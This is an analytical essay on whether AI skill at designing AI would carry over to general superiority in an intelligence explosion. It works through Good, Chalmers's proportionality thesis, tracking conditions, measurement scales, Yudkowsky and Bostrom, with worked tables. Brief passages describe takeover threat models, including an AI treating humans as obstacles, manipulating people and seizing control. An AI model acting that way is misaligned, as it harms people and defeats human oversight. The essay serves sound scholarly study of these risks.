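# The Inductive Step of the Intelligence-Explosion Argument: From Better at Designing AI to Better at Everything

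## What is the intelligence-explosion argument, and which step is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems builds a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the idea in 1959 and 1965. Much of the hope and fear about superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in general, not just in one field) rests on this idea.

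The argument for expecting such an explosion is short. Suppose engineers build an AI that is at least as good as human experts at designing AI. That AI designs a better one, the better one designs a better one still, and after enough rounds machines surpass people in every way, speed included. It has three parts:

1. Base case: some AI is at least as good as human experts at designing AI.
2. Inductive step: if one generation is better than the last, it will build a next generation that is better again, and better in every way.
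3. Conclusion: after enough generations, AI is far better than people at everything.

The dispute is over the second part. Someone can accept that machines will match the best AI engineers, or already do, and still doubt that the rest follows.

### Dominoes

The terms "base case" and "inductive step" come from proof by induction in mathematics. The base case shows that a statement P is true of 1. The inductive step shows that whenever P is true of a positive whole number n, it is also true of n+1. Together they prove that P is true of every positive whole number. Similarly, a whole row of dominoes will fall if the first one falls and each stands close enough to the next to knock it over.

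For AI, let P(n) be the statement that generation n is a better designer of AI than generation n−1, counting people as generation 0. The base case, P(1), is that the first generation of machines designs AI better than people do. The inductive step is that, for every n from 1 onward, if generation n is a better designer than its predecessor, then generation n+1 will be better still. A laboratory whose AI outdoes its own engineers at designing AI has established the base case but not the inductive step.

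Mathematicians can prove an inductive step for all n at once, but nobody can do that for machines that don't exist yet. Support for the step has to come from reasoning about what makes a good designer and from measurements of the generations so far. A single failure would stop the progression, although the step only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

### Good started from the other end

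Most later writers quote a passage from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build others that surpass it. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would soon be far less intelligent than machines. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often stop just before this condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

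Good's machine is better than people at everything before the explosion begins. Its skill at design follows from that definition, just as someone who beats everyone at every sport must also beat them at tennis, so the argument needs no evidence about how abilities are related. But its base case is very demanding, because someone first has to build a machine that is better than people at everything.

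The version now in dispute runs in the opposite direction, from one ability, designing AI, to all of them. That is like inferring that a tennis champion will win at every other sport, which might be true of some unusual athlete but needs an argument.

Good had come closer to this direction a few years earlier in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine "good enough" to start designing a better machine. An explosion would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good did not specify what the machine had to be good enough at.

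Steve Newman, a software engineer, states the argument clearly in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In his version, people eventually create an AI slightly better than they are at AI design. That AI should therefore be able to design an AI better than itself, which should be able to design its own improved successor, and so on. Newman sets out this reasoning in order to question it, because each further improvement may also take more effort. His summary describes the first AI as better *at AI design* but the second only as *better*, an easily missed change that takes the argument from one skill to general superiority. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a similarly general word when it reports the view of many in the industry that AIs will do AI research to train "smarter" models, which will do still more research.

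Some recent versions of the argument start with a broader machine. François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the argument, describes its premise as a "seed AI" whose general problem-solving ability slightly exceeds that of humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes this description in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) before answering his objections. Such a seed AI would start with much of the breadth that Newman's machine would still have to acquire.

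The narrow start deserves the closer look because it resembles what AI companies intend. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the leading companies talk more and more about having an AI system design and build its successor. They could succeed at that well before any machine met Good's definition.

### What "designing an AI" means in practice

The core of a present-day AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set by training rather than written by hand. Developers choose the network's structure, gather data, and run a training procedure that changes the numbers little by little until the network predicts the data well. Further training rewards it for succeeding at tasks, such as writing code that works. In 1965, Good guessed some of this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very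 large artificial neural net and to learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

Training an AI system takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", on specialised chips. So does research, because researchers usually test an idea for improving training by training something with it. AI research therefore has two main inputs, thinking and compute, and an AI that designs AI directly supplies only the thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if extra thinking is of little use without extra compute, a growing number of artificial researchers will run short of machines to test their ideas on, and the process will stall. Newman, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, cited an estimate that staff made up only 18 per cent of the cost of training a state-of-the-art system and hardware made up most of the rest.

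Design ability is the ability to create AI systems this way, by thinking of a better structure, training method or set of data, testing it, and telling whether it helped. AI has done parts of this work for years. Ord lists systems that found better procedures for training neural networks (2016) and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic central to these networks (2022). The list also includes more recent systems that write code for new AI systems or run experiments to improve them.

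Researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement. AI helps build better AI, which then helps with the next round. Ord uses the term for an AI that rewrites its own code, for one that builds an entirely new system, and for cases where humans still do almost all the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes the loop as something that can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. It also notes, importantly for the inductive step, that improving one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices saves compute for everybody, but it may not make the program that found it better at making other discoveries.

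To measure progress, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names three that test machine-learning research ability: PaperBench, RE-Bench and MLE-Bench. Because models tend to approach the maximum score on such tests, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has introduced a measure with no maximum, based on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A benchmark covers only the kinds of work in its tasks. A rising score on research engineering is evidence about a model's ability to design AI, but only a different test can show whether the model has also become a better negotiator.

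### One step, two claims

Induction can extend only the property established in its base case. Here the base case is a machine that is good at designing AI, so induction alone can show at most that each machine in the series is better at designing AI than the last. The claim that the machines also become "better in every way" needs separate support. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) separates the two claims and states each formally.

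The first is self-amplification, meaning that more design ability brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems with design ability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a simpler version to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the improvement that matters is in a system's capacity to improve rather than in its performance on tasks.

The claim is easiest to accept for the first round. In Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument, people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than anything people can design. Since the machine is itself something people designed, it can design something better than itself. (A machine that merely equalled human experts would need some further advantage, such as running in many copies at once.) The second round is harder to accept. The second machine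 is already the best the first could do, so to go further it has to be a better *designer* than the first, not only better at whatever else the first was aiming for. The gains must also not shrink too quickly. If each were half as large as the one before, every generation would beat its predecessor, but capability would still level off.

The second claim is the one Chalmers calls correlation: other abilities rise as design ability rises.

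Self-amplification and correlation can each hold without the other. Suppose an AI called A builds B, and B builds C, with all three trained only on code, network designs and experimental results. B could be twice as good a designer as A, and C twice as good as B, while C is no better than A at medicine or bargaining, so self-amplification would hold without correlation. Now suppose instead that A discovers a training method that makes B a better designer, doctor and negotiator, but B, despite its greater skill, finds no further improvements and never builds C. Correlation holds in this case, but self-amplification fails. Chalmers takes the first possibility seriously, noting that programming ability might grow rapidly without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace.

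An AI could also be broadly capable without being very good at designing AI. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of an AI with enough general intelligence to run a household but not to work in an AI laboratory. Such an AI would not set off an intelligence explosion, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit research. The example doesn't count against Good's argument, because his machine beats the best human at everything, but it suggests that below that level an AI could be generally capable without being good at designing AI, or the reverse.

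Because the claims are separate, an objection to one can leave the other untouched. Newman's doubt about rising effort concerns self-amplification. So does the suggestion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), that machine design may show diminishing returns as chess does, which would make Good's "unquestionably" too strong. Neither bears on whether a much better designer, if one existed, would also be a much better scientist. Conversely, the view that AI systems can easily have one skill without another gives no reason to expect them to stop getting better at designing AI.

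Speed complicates the phrase "in every way" a little further. Chalmers treats speed as independent of intelligence, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is not more intelligent. A new generation of machines could therefore be more intelligent than the last but slower.

### Why breadth matters for risk

If skill at designing AI did not correlate with any other ability, an intelligence explosion would produce machines that excelled only at designing AI. They could still do harm through whatever someone had them build, but this is not what people usually fear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the danger as a system that surpasses humans at scientific research, strategic planning, social manipulation and technological development, and can therefore pursue whatever goals it has learned, treating humans as an obstacle to work around. Only the last of those abilities is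 close to designing AI. A system that could not predict how people would react to it, or carry out a plan over months against opposition, would be unlikely to take control from anyone, however good the neural networks it designed. Different dangers require different abilities, but hardly any require AI design alone. The hoped-for benefits also depend on a range of abilities. Chalmers writes that people care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world or bringing about world peace. Most of these capacities do not amplify themselves, so they can explode only to the extent that they rise together with one that does.

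## What would have to be true for the step to be valid?

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The popular form of the inductive step is invalid because it moves from "better at designing AI" to "better". Chalmers sets out premises that would make it valid, first for a single quantity called intelligence and then for separate abilities.

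### One quantity called intelligence

Chalmers defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
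4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them. Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later stage.

To get from AI to AI+, engineers only need a method that they can improve a little. If they produce AI by machine learning, for example, they can probably go on to improve the learning algorithm. Not every method can be improved in this way. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but being better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. The induction begins only with the step from AI+ to AI++.

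Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AIₙ₊₁ is by definition a machine that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. The inductive step is that if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist. Enough steps of at least δ lead to AI++.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink so fast that the series levels off. Chalmers replied in 2012 that the definition excludes such a series, since every increase must be at least δ. He is right, but the definition also means that if improvements shrink below δ, the series ends and the inductive step is false.

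The step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only needs to hold for one class of systems whose members can build further members of the class, and for perhaps a hundred generations. The first system could even be far below human level overall, provided it could improve itself.

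The thesis links intelligence to the ability to design intelligence, but a system might have one without the other. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh's objection that the argument confuses intelligence at a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) mainly disputes the assumed rate of growth, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also lists the charge that Chalmers conflates design ability with intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that the thesis could fail because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. His other version of the argument avoids this problem by starting from design ability.

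### Two abilities instead of one

Let G be a positive number that measures design ability, and let H be a positive number that measures some other ability we care about, such as medical research. A higher number means more ability.

Chalmers then defines G' ("G prime"), which measures a system's capacity to create systems with G. G'(x) is the highest value of G among all the systems that x can create. If people have a G of 1 and the best AI designer they can build has a G of 1.1, then people's G' is 1.1.

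Teaching shows why G and G' are different. When Chalmers discussed the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parody of Good, in which a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Here G is how well someone teaches, and G' is how good a teacher their best pupil can become. As Chalmers notes, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns in any case. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to argue that AI design differs from teaching in these respects.

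Two definitions say how closely one ability has to follow another:

- **Strict tracking.** G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). So 10 per cent more G always comes with at least 10 per cent more H.
- **Loose tracking.** G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H. So enough G brings as much H as you like, but it may take an enormous amount of G.

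G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more G than we have and G strictly tracks G' along the resulting line of ever-better designers. The two premises of the whole argument are now that G is self-amplifying and that G loosely tracks H. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, both will rise far beyond human levels.

### Deriving the conclusion

The proof is short:

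1. People can build AI₁, whose G is higher than theirs. Let δ now stand for the ratio of the two, G(AI₁)/G(people), which is greater than 1.
2. G strictly tracks G'. Since AI₁ has δ times as much G as people have, it has at least δ times as much G'.
3. People's G' is at least G(AI₁), because they were able to build AI₁. So AI₁ can build a machine, AI₂, whose G is at least δ × G(AI₁).
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later machine. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level, and δⁿ eventually exceeds any number.
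5. G loosely tracks H, so H eventually exceeds any number as well.

Suppose each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, so that δ is 1.1. A hundredfold increase in G then takes 49 generations (log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3, rounded up). If superhuman medical research requires a thousandfold increase, it arrives after 73 generations. The hundredfold increase takes 463 generations if G grows by 1 per cent each time, and 7 if G doubles.

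Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month and half a century at one a year. To argue that the explosion would be fast, Chalmers adds the premise that machines above human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Strict tracking of G' is a demanding condition. If gains began at 10 per cent and halved with every generation, the proportion would fail at once, and G would never get more than about 21 per cent above the human level. The condition also has to hold across the change from human designers to artificial ones, because step 2 compares people with a machine. A constant ratio also means exponential growth, which has to continue through many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad considers that a very strong assumption.

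There is little evidence yet on whether the step is valid. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) restates self-amplification as a threshold that is met when an improvement in AI research ability adds enough to future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. It observes that current evaluations measure parts of this loop, but not how much an improvement in research ability raises the productivity of later AI development. Researchers therefore lack benchmarks for what Chalmers calls G', although they have them for G.

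### Why it is not enough that H rises with G

A correlation between G and H, where H rises whenever G does, is too weak to support the conclusion. The table below compares three ways H might depend on G, with people's score set at 1 on both abilities.

| G | Generations needed at 10% each | H = G | H = 1 + log₁₀ G | H = 2 − 1/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
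| 100 | 49 | 100 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 1,000 | 4 | 1.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 145 | 1,000,000 | 7 | 1.999999 |

In every column, H rises whenever G does, but in the last column H never reaches 2, so loose tracking fails there. Even a machine with a million times our design ability would be less than twice as good as we are at H. Reading a blurred X-ray might be like this, because the image contains only so much information and a good radiologist already extracts much of it.

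The logarithm has no ceiling, so loose tracking holds and the theorem applies, but each tenfold increase in G adds only 1 to H. For H to reach 100, G would have to rise to 10⁹⁹, which takes 2,392 generations at 10 per cent each. The conclusion would be true, but while G exploded, H would rise by only about 0.04 per generation, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Something similar could happen with real AI systems. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They write that capability will grow only linearly if steady gains require exponentially more effective compute, but exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. They leave open whether either case is right or the truth lies in between, but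 cite evidence that benchmark performance has recently risen faster than linearly over time.

Loose tracking is also a weaker condition than "better in every way", because it does not require H to rise in every generation. H could stay flat for sixty generations, or fall, as long as a high enough G eventually raised it. A generation that designs AI better than its predecessor but negotiates worse is compatible with Chalmers's theorem but not with the inductive step as people usually state it.

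### Some abilities, or all of them

The theorem deals with one H at a time. To conclude that medical research will explode, you have to show that G loosely tracks medical research. You have to show the same separately for negotiation and for military strategy. The proof doesn't supply any of these premises.

The claim also cannot hold for every ability. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where no player can be more intelligent than one who follows the optimal strategy. This exception is harmless, but it means the claim has to be about a list of abilities rather than "everything".

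If G loosely tracks every ability on a finite list, the theorem implies that a single machine will eventually have them all. Suppose that superhuman medical research requires a thousandfold increase in G and superhuman negotiation a ten-thousandfold one. After 97 generations of 10 per cent growth, the current machine has passed both thresholds and is superhuman at both. But loose tracking is a strong assumption, because it means that every sufficiently good designer of AI would also have to be an excellent doctor and an excellent negotiator.

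Chalmers therefore offers a weaker premise. Let H' measure the capacity to *create* systems with H. G only has to track H' loosely. Where design ability is only weakly correlated with some other ability, Chalmers expects it to be more strongly correlated with the capacity to create systems that have that ability. In his example, a better designer will not necessarily be happier, but it may well be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, an AI that knows no medicine might be able to train a brilliant medical researcher.

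This premise is easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The high values of H may appear in what Chalmers calls "a line of offshoots", while the designers themselves get no better at H. Those values will appear only if the designers choose to build the offshoots. There may also be a different offshoot for each ability. A designer might be able to create a superb doctor and a superb negotiator but not one system that is both.

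For the argument to produce a single system that is good at everything on the list, H has to cover all the abilities together. H could be, for instance, a system's *lowest* score on any ability on the list. The premise would then be that better designers can create systems whose lowest score is higher and higher. That might be false even if better designers could improve each ability separately, for example if training for one ability made the system worse at another.

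Chalmers also allows that G and H may be jointly self-amplifying, so that high values of both lead to higher values of each. For example, good AI research may require scientific judgement as well as programming skill. The process would then stop unless judgement improved along with programming, so any explosion would include both.

### The choice of scale

All this depends on how we assign numbers to abilities. Suppose every designer can build a successor with 1.1 times its own G, so that G strictly tracks G'. Suppose we then give each system a new score, B, equal to the base-10 logarithm of its G. The machines are unchanged and the new scores put them in the same order, so by Chalmers's definition B measures the same ability as G. But each generation now adds 0.041 to the score. A designer with a B of 1 can build a successor with 1.041, and a designer with a B of 2 can build one with 2.041.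 Doubling B multiplies the capacity to create systems with B by only 1.96, so strict tracking fails and B is not self-amplifying.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about.

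Intuition may tell us which of two systems is the better designer, but strict tracking needs ratios. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies a standard classification of scales to AI:

- A leaderboard is an ordinal scale. It ranks model A above model B, but not by how much.
- An ability score that a statistical model infers from test answers is at best on an interval scale. The gaps between scores mean something, but the zero point is arbitrary.
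- Training time and energy use are on ratio scales. They have a true zero, so it makes sense to speak of "10 per cent more".

An interval scale has an arbitrary zero, so scores of 10 and 11 could be relabelled 100 and 101, which would turn an improvement of 10 per cent into one of 1 per cent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes ratio scales for AI abilities, where zero stands for a task that demands nothing of the ability. But the scales begin with raters sorting tasks into levels from 0 to 5, which only puts the tasks in order. The scale's builders chose to treat level 4 as twice level 2.

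Perrier also warns that a single scale of capability may not exist, because one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. This is a reason to discuss separate abilities, as Chalmers does, rather than "intelligence". But the warning also applies to design ability, since one system might be better at choosing training data and worse at finding out why a training run failed.

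Rescaling already causes confusion about chess. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength.

Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures similar if unlimited growth on either one implies unlimited growth on the other. G and log G are similar in this sense, so if either reaches infinity in a finite time, the other does too, but one can grow faster than exponentially when the other does not. Replacing G and H by their logarithms also preserves loose tracking, which depends only on whether enough G takes H past any given level, but it does not preserve strict tracking,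 as the example of B showed.

A narrow measure and a broad one may not be similar at all. Ord describes a case in which progress in one domain goes to infinity, meaning that AI has effectively solved that domain's problems, while a measure covering more domains stays finite. This is the same difference as the one between G and H, and changing the units cannot remove it.

Hutter shows that a choice of scale can also create an explosion. One formal measure of intelligence gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 for its average performance across all possible environments, so at face value, intelligence on this scale cannot explode. But if a series of chess programs has a score, I, that climbs steadily towards 1 (perfect play), we could report 1/(1 − I) instead. A program at 0.9 would then get 10, one at 0.99 would get 100, and the score would go to infinity as play approached perfection.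 Hutter thinks the original scale describes chess better, but adds that a tiny lead on such a scale could decide a competition, as split seconds do in sport.

The step fails at once on a more unusual measure of intelligence. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) rates a machine by the ordinals it knows, which are numbers that continue counting past infinity. If a machine designs another, and knows the new machine's code and that it is truthful, the new machine always scores lower than its designer. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, so such a line of machines designing machines could not go on forever. The result requires the designer to know that its product is truthful, and developers of today's neural networks do not know this about theirs. It also permits an explosion if several designers work together.

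Asking about specific achievements is one way to keep the choice of scale from deciding the answer. For example, whether some generation of AI can develop a working vaccine in a week does not depend on how anyone scores its ability.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", using "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Each of these three conditions can fail, and he does not claim to have a knockdown argument against any of the failures.

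**Manifestation obstacles** are cases where people or machines could create better systems but do not. Chalmers considers these the most serious kind of obstacle, and thinks the most likely one is a lack of motivation. Governments might ban the work, or the machines might conclude that creating successors was not in their interests. A single machine that strongly valued creating better ones could overcome this obstacle, unless other advanced machines already existed and held it back.

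Disasters and shortages are also manifestation obstacles. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, although he expects the energy supply to last for many generations of AI. He notes that a shortage could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and says the difference matters little for his purposes. It matters more in a forecast. If a chip shortage is a defeater, the theorem can be true without an explosion following, because its conclusion applies only in the absence of defeaters.

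**Correlation obstacles** arise if G amplifies itself but does not increase the abilities we care about. Chalmers calls the extent of correlation "a substantive open question". He suspects, partly because of H', that enough abilities will correlate to make any explosion interesting. This is a much weaker claim than "better in every way".

**Structural obstacles** prevent self-amplification itself, and Chalmers distinguishes three. There might be an upper limit on intelligence not far above us, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued for a different limit, that ordinary computers can never create a machine in a more powerful class of computation. Chalmers answered that AI++ would not have to be in a more powerful class, since intelligence can range from a mouse's to Einstein's even within the ordinary class.

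People might also be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers doubts this, at least for abilities such as programming.

The remaining obstacle is diminishing returns, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural one. He still finds the proportionality thesis fairly plausible, because small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's work, unlike an average person's, led to something as important as the computer. But the computer was not a better designer of computers than Turing. The example shows that a little more G can produce a far more valuable invention, but not that it produces a correspondingly better designer, which the proof requires.

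If returns diminish, Chalmers relies instead on speed and numbers. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He suggests that such a system would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its algorithms were close to the best possible. This argument requires a vast amount of computing power but not the proportionality thesis.

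In his 2012 reply, Chalmers expresses "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. He writes that the success of his arguments may depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences.

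## Does a better AI designer always build a still better one?

Each machine in a series can be better than the last, yet the total improvement can stay small if the gains shrink, so self-amplification requires gains that stay in proportion. Chalmers offers little direct evidence that they will. He suggests that a 10 per cent rise in the relevant abilities would lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by significantly more than 10 per cent, and he supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person.

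Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that returns were high then but deny that they will stay high through many generations of machines. The example also requires Turing to have been only slightly better at design than the average person, which is not obvious. Our best evidence of his ability is what he designed, and it suggests a very large difference.

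### Reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013) makes a fuller case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks what return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and illustrates the question with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k stays above 1. The first self-sustaining pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, but its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

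For AI, k stands for the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes:

- If k is well below 1, the process fizzles. Engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than von Neumann did because the easy discoveries have gone, and a million copies would achieve only a little more than one.
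- If k is slightly above 1, AI grows as the world economy does, exponentially but at a pace that gives people some chance to react.
- If k is far above 1 and each round is quick, an AI can rewrite its own software and leave human abilities behind before anyone has built a new chip factory.

He expects the third outcome, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. Evolving *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor with a much smaller brain. Our ancestors' brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If brains had become much harder to improve, other species should also have had time to catch up with the leader, as happened with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead.

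A critic could reply that natural selection probably acted more and more strongly on brains, so later periods involved more selection than earlier ones of the same length. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but argues that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises an animal's fitness by 3 per cent has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 875 generations to do so if there are half a million animals. Mutations with a much smaller benefit would nearly always disappear, so the brain's evolution would almost have stopped if improvements had become tiny.

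Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a roughly steady rate. A self-improving AI would improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so its progress should accelerate if successive improvements are as hard to find as they were for natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore expects any AI that works without outside help either to stall early or to take off, with few cases in between. This prediction doesn't cover a laboratory where people and AI improve the next model together, because there the AI has help.

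The fossil record covers only the stretch from ape to human. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for the difficulty of improving minds to rise sharply just above our level, and that engineers, who can plan ahead, should do better than blind mutation. Both points are reasonable. But self-amplification depends on how much more improvement a better mind can produce, as well as on how hard minds are to improve. Evolution provides evidence about the difficulty, but very little about what a better mind adds, because our ancestors were not designing their descendants' brains.

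### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts both factors into one formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom expects effort to rise when AI reaches human level, because success will attract money and people. He expects it to rise faster still after the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks superintelligence will probably follow within minutes to years if recalcitrance stays low.

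*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on what Bostrom assumes about optimization power and recalcitrance. For the argument to work, recalcitrance must not rise much between crossover and superintelligence, and either crossover must be close or growth must already be explosive before it.

The guide uses Google to show how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its own engineers use it too, but if searching takes up 0.5 per cent of their working time, they save only 0.05 per cent of that time overall, and their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that does a small part of AI research speeds up its own improvement only slightly, however good it is at that part.

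Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A human-level AI could read the whole internet, or run on much more hardware. If the AI were a computer copy of a human brain, programmers could simplify it to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that such changes would help but sees no reason to think they would produce a superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and it "has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that only one last insight might be missing, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without supporting it. A member of the reading group objected that developers would probably have used the extra data and hardware on the way to human level. This has proved a good objection, since developers train today's language models on much of the internet from the start.

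To get growth faster than exponential, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. As evidence, he cites advances in software and Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of capacity must take less and less effort to add.

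Thorstad shows that research effort was not constant. Economists estimate that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Both points undermine Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance. An intelligence explosion could still happen if recalcitrance rose, but only if effort rose faster.

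### Gains that shrink

Gains that start at 10 per cent and halve with every generation, Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, correspond to a k of one half. They never stop, but multiplying them together shows why they can't take design ability more than about 21 per cent above the human level:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The first five generations provide nearly all of this increase. The infinitely many that follow add less than one percentage point between them.

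It would be a mistake to conclude that diminishing returns always prevent an explosion. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | First three gains | Limit of design ability (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 |
| 99% | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | about 17,000 |
| 100% | 10%, 10%, 10% | none |

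Chalmers's proof fails in the first three rows because the gains do not stay in proportion. But design ability in the third row still rises a hundredfold after 65 generations, compared with 49 if the gains had not shrunk, so the ceiling is no reason for reassurance.

The absence of a ceiling does not guarantee an explosion either. If the first generation improved design ability by 10 per cent, and later generations by a half of 10 per cent, a third, a quarter and so on, design ability would have no upper limit but would take more than 600 generations to double. "Returns diminish" and "there is no limit" are therefore both too vague to settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and both sides need to say how fast the gains shrink.

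### Making an equal is not enough

The first gain isn't guaranteed either. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, supposes that people can eventually create an artificial mind equal to a human one. That mind could then create another equal, and so on, but it does not follow that any of them could improve itself without limit. AI researchers called the belief that a machine could do so the "bootstrap fallacy". They had spent decades watching self-improving programs stall. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but they stalled as well.

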